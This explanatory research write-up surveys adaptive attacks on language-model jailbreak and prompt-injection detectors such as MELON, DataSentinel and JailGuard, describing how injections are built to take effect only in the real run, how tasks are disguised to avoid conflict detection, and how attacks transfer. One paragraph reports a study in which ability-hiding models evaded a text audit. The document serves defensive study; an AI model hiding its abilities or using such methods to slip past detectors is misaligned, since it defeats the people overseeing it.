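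Having to pass the check also slows the attacker's search. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG normally tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries in total. Testing every candidate on eight altered copies would take about two million queries. The attack on feature squeezing took roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary version, but still only 20 seconds per image.

Evading the check is rarely impossible, because its alterations must leave harmless requests intact for the system to remain useful. The meaning of a request therefore usually survives them, so an attacker can put the harmful effect in a story or an argument instead of a fragile string of characters.

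### Two ways to look coherent

An attack that works on every variant defeats checks in which all the variants contain the attack and differing results raise an alarm. It would not defeat MELON, which raises an alarm when an injection takes effect both with and without the user's request.

To evade MELON, an attacker must make the injected instruction take effect in the real run but not in the defender's comparison run. The same approach works against known-answer detection, where the comparison run is the test with the secret key. An attack on JailGuard instead has to keep working when JailGuard alters the input.

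A defender could run both kinds of check. To evade both, an injection would have to work under every rewording of the user's request and do nothing when the request is absent. This rules out some attacks, but others can meet both conditions. The forged rent email does, because it takes effect only when the user asks to pay the rent, however they word the request.

### Twelve defences and five hundred people

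The largest adaptive test of language-model defences is the one by Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used four families of attack:

- gradient-based methods, which use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help;
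- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks;
- search, in which a language model repeatedly modifies the most successful attacks so far;
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack method they thought most likely to work. The attacks had a success rate above 90 percent against most of the 12 defences. The researchers checked the successes by hand, because an optimised attack can fool both the defence and an automated judge.

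MELON is one of the two defences that compare a model's behaviour across queries. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded against it 76 percent of the time with no information about how MELON works, and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of the published method. The successful attacks took effect only in the run that contained the user's request. Participants in the competition also found 69 injections that got past MELON.

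In MELON's original tests on the same model, fixed attacks succeeded 1.27 percent of the time against MELON and 28.5 percent of the time with no defence. Much of the difference must therefore come from the new attacks being stronger rather than from a particular flaw in MELON. The published account omits the search attack's success rate on the undefended model, so it is hard to tell how much protection MELON still provides. But the optimised attacks by AttriGuard's developers also beat MELON most of the time, so two teams using different attacks and models reached similar results.

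DataSentinel, the detector trained to be easily hijacked, did no better. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to create attacks that made a model classify spam when the user had asked about sentiment, and the reverse. The detector missed every injection, and the model performed the attacker's task with more than 80 percent accuracy, about as well as without a defence. The attacks presented the new task as a way of doing the assigned one, so the detector had no obvious conflict of instructions to react to. The test covered two of the seven tasks in the original evaluation, but both are ordinary, and there is no clear reason the others would be safer.

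These rates describe how often a persistent attacker with plenty of computing power can succeed after many attempts, not how often an average attacker succeeds. Nasr and colleagues defend allowing that much computing power by arguing that a defence is not secure in the sense that encryption is if a cluster of ordinary chips can break it in a day. Even so, their automated attacks did not reach the upper limit. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

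### Tests by the developers themselves

Some developers test their detectors against attackers who adapt, but those attackers vary widely in strength. DataSentinel's developers tested it against handwritten attacks designed to evade it and against GCG, and it caught almost all of them. The later result shows that these tests established little about how well the detector withstands adaptive attacks.

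*Gradient Cuff* (2024) describes a jailbreak detector that estimates how sharply a model's tendency to refuse changes when the query changes slightly. Its developers adapted GCG to look for strings that worked on both the original query and its altered copies. The adapted attack lowered the detector's score, but not by enough. On Vicuna, three-quarters of the adapted attacks scored above 375, and the alarm threshold was 131. This test is better than most because the attacker knew the check and targeted it directly. However, Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other three families of attack. The failure may reflect GCG's weakness more than the detector's strength, as with Carlini and Wagner's first attempt.

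A gradient-based attack can also succeed. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes attackers with full knowledge of existing jailbreak detectors, whose search penalised prompts that triggered the detector. The detectors then caught almost none of the attacks.

*DoubtProbe*, which rebuilds a request from a summary and looks for missing content, reports three search attacks against the complete system on 100 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded on 4, 10 and 22 percent of the requests. The 10 percent figure is for PAIR, whose fixed prompts had succeeded 4.9 percent of the time. All three attacks could react to the system's final responses, but they were general-purpose methods, not designed around the rebuilding step. An attacker who understood that step would have good reason to avoid codes and write fluent role-play, on which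 DoubtProbe was already weakest. So 22 percent is better seen as a lower limit on what a well-informed attacker could achieve.

JailGuard's published rates come from tests on 15 known kinds of attack on text and images, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not perform as well on new kinds. The attacks they collected were also written to beat the model rather than the detector, so their writers had no reason to make them survive alteration. AgentSentry's developers did test attacks aimed at its mechanism and reported only two successes, but no outside team appears to have repeated the test.

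In a November 2026 study of models that hide their abilities, Soopal and colleagues cut a text audit's AUROC from 0.978 to 0.560 with two rounds of retraining. They did not test C³, the detector that compares answers across paraphrases.

### Secret variants

Developers have several replies to these results. One is to choose the variants at random and keep the choice secret, much as a lock's design can be public if the key is not. Xu and colleagues tried this with the step that turns each pixel of a digit black or white, by drawing the cutoff between the two at random. They then let the attacker adapt again by aiming at three different cutoffs at once. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with no limit on how much the image could change:

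| Attacker's goal | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong digit | 68 | 17.0 | 46.5 |
| The next digit up | 44 | 16.2 | 34.5 |
| The least likely digit | 24 | 7.6 | 28.5 |

Randomness helped considerably, but most of the benefit disappeared once attackers allowed for it. The adapted attacks distorted the images more, and many became unrecognisable. Carlini and Wagner also found that randomness hindered attackers more than anything else they tested, and in 2017 they called it the most promising direction for further work.

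There is less reason for optimism with language models. In the first of the two tests by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker could not see MELON's neutral task, yet the attacker's search still succeeded 76 percent of the time. Choosing the neutral task at random would not obviously stop an attack that works only when the user's request is present, because any neutral task replaces that request.

### Limits on queries and monitoring for a search

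An attacker who has to search for a working input needs many queries, so an operator could limit how many each user may send. A cap of 1,000 a day would make GCG's 256,000 queries impractical on the live system. It would hardly affect PAIR, whose developers claim jailbreaks in twenty queries. An attacker can also open several accounts, or practise on a similar model and send only the finished attack. Carlini and Wagner tested this second approach on the detector with randomly disabled parts. Attacks built on one digit classifier fooled a second, trained on different data, 90 percent of the time, and 98 percent with slightly larger changes to the images. None of the tests described here measures how much a query limit alone would protect a consistency check.

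Defenders can also examine queries in batches. Each attempt in a search may look harmless, but hundreds of near-copies of one prompt are a sign that somebody is probing the system. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by researchers working with the UK's AI Security Institute, presents an attack that defeated safeguards deployed by two AI companies, and concludes that an effective defence has to monitor batches as well as single interactions.

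*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes comparing a model's internal activations on recent traffic with its activations on a reference set known to contain no attacks. A two-sample test checks whether two collections plausibly come from the same source, much as the permutation test on harmless paraphrases compares two groups of answers. The proposed test detected jailbreaks of a Llama 3 model significantly better than standard two-sample tests did.

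That result compares one statistical test with others, so it doesn't show what happens when attackers disguise their queries or spread them out. Attack queries are also a small fraction of real traffic. If one query in 1,000 is part of an attacker's search, a batch of 10,000 contains about ten. In earlier work on image classifiers, Carlini and Wagner ran a standard two-sample test on batches made up entirely of adversarial photographs, and it could not distinguish them from ordinary ones even with 10,000 in the batch. That test compared the images themselves, and activations may reveal more. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) argues against another version of batch monitoring, which groups similar queries.

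Batch monitoring can at best detect the search for a working attack, not the finished attack. This is a serious gap for prompt injection, because an attacker can perfect the injection on their own copy of the agent and then send the victim a single email.

### Layers

The remaining option is to combine a consistency check with other defences. As with false alarms, a second check helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. Attackers who know about both checks can also look for inputs that evade both.

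He, Wei and colleagues tested a combination of three image detectors that different teams had developed separately. Evading all three at once required changes about 60 percent larger than fooling the unprotected classifier, but the changes were still invisible. This is partly because attacks often transfer between detectors. Images built to evade one detector also evaded another 18 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Nasr and colleagues likewise found that adding more filters to a language model did not stop their attacks.

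They still recommend detectors as part of a broader defence, since many real attackers reuse a prompt they found online. Fixed collections of attack prompts represent those attackers fairly well, so the detection rates in developers' papers are a reasonable guide to how a check will perform against them, at least until somebody publishes a prompt that gets past it.
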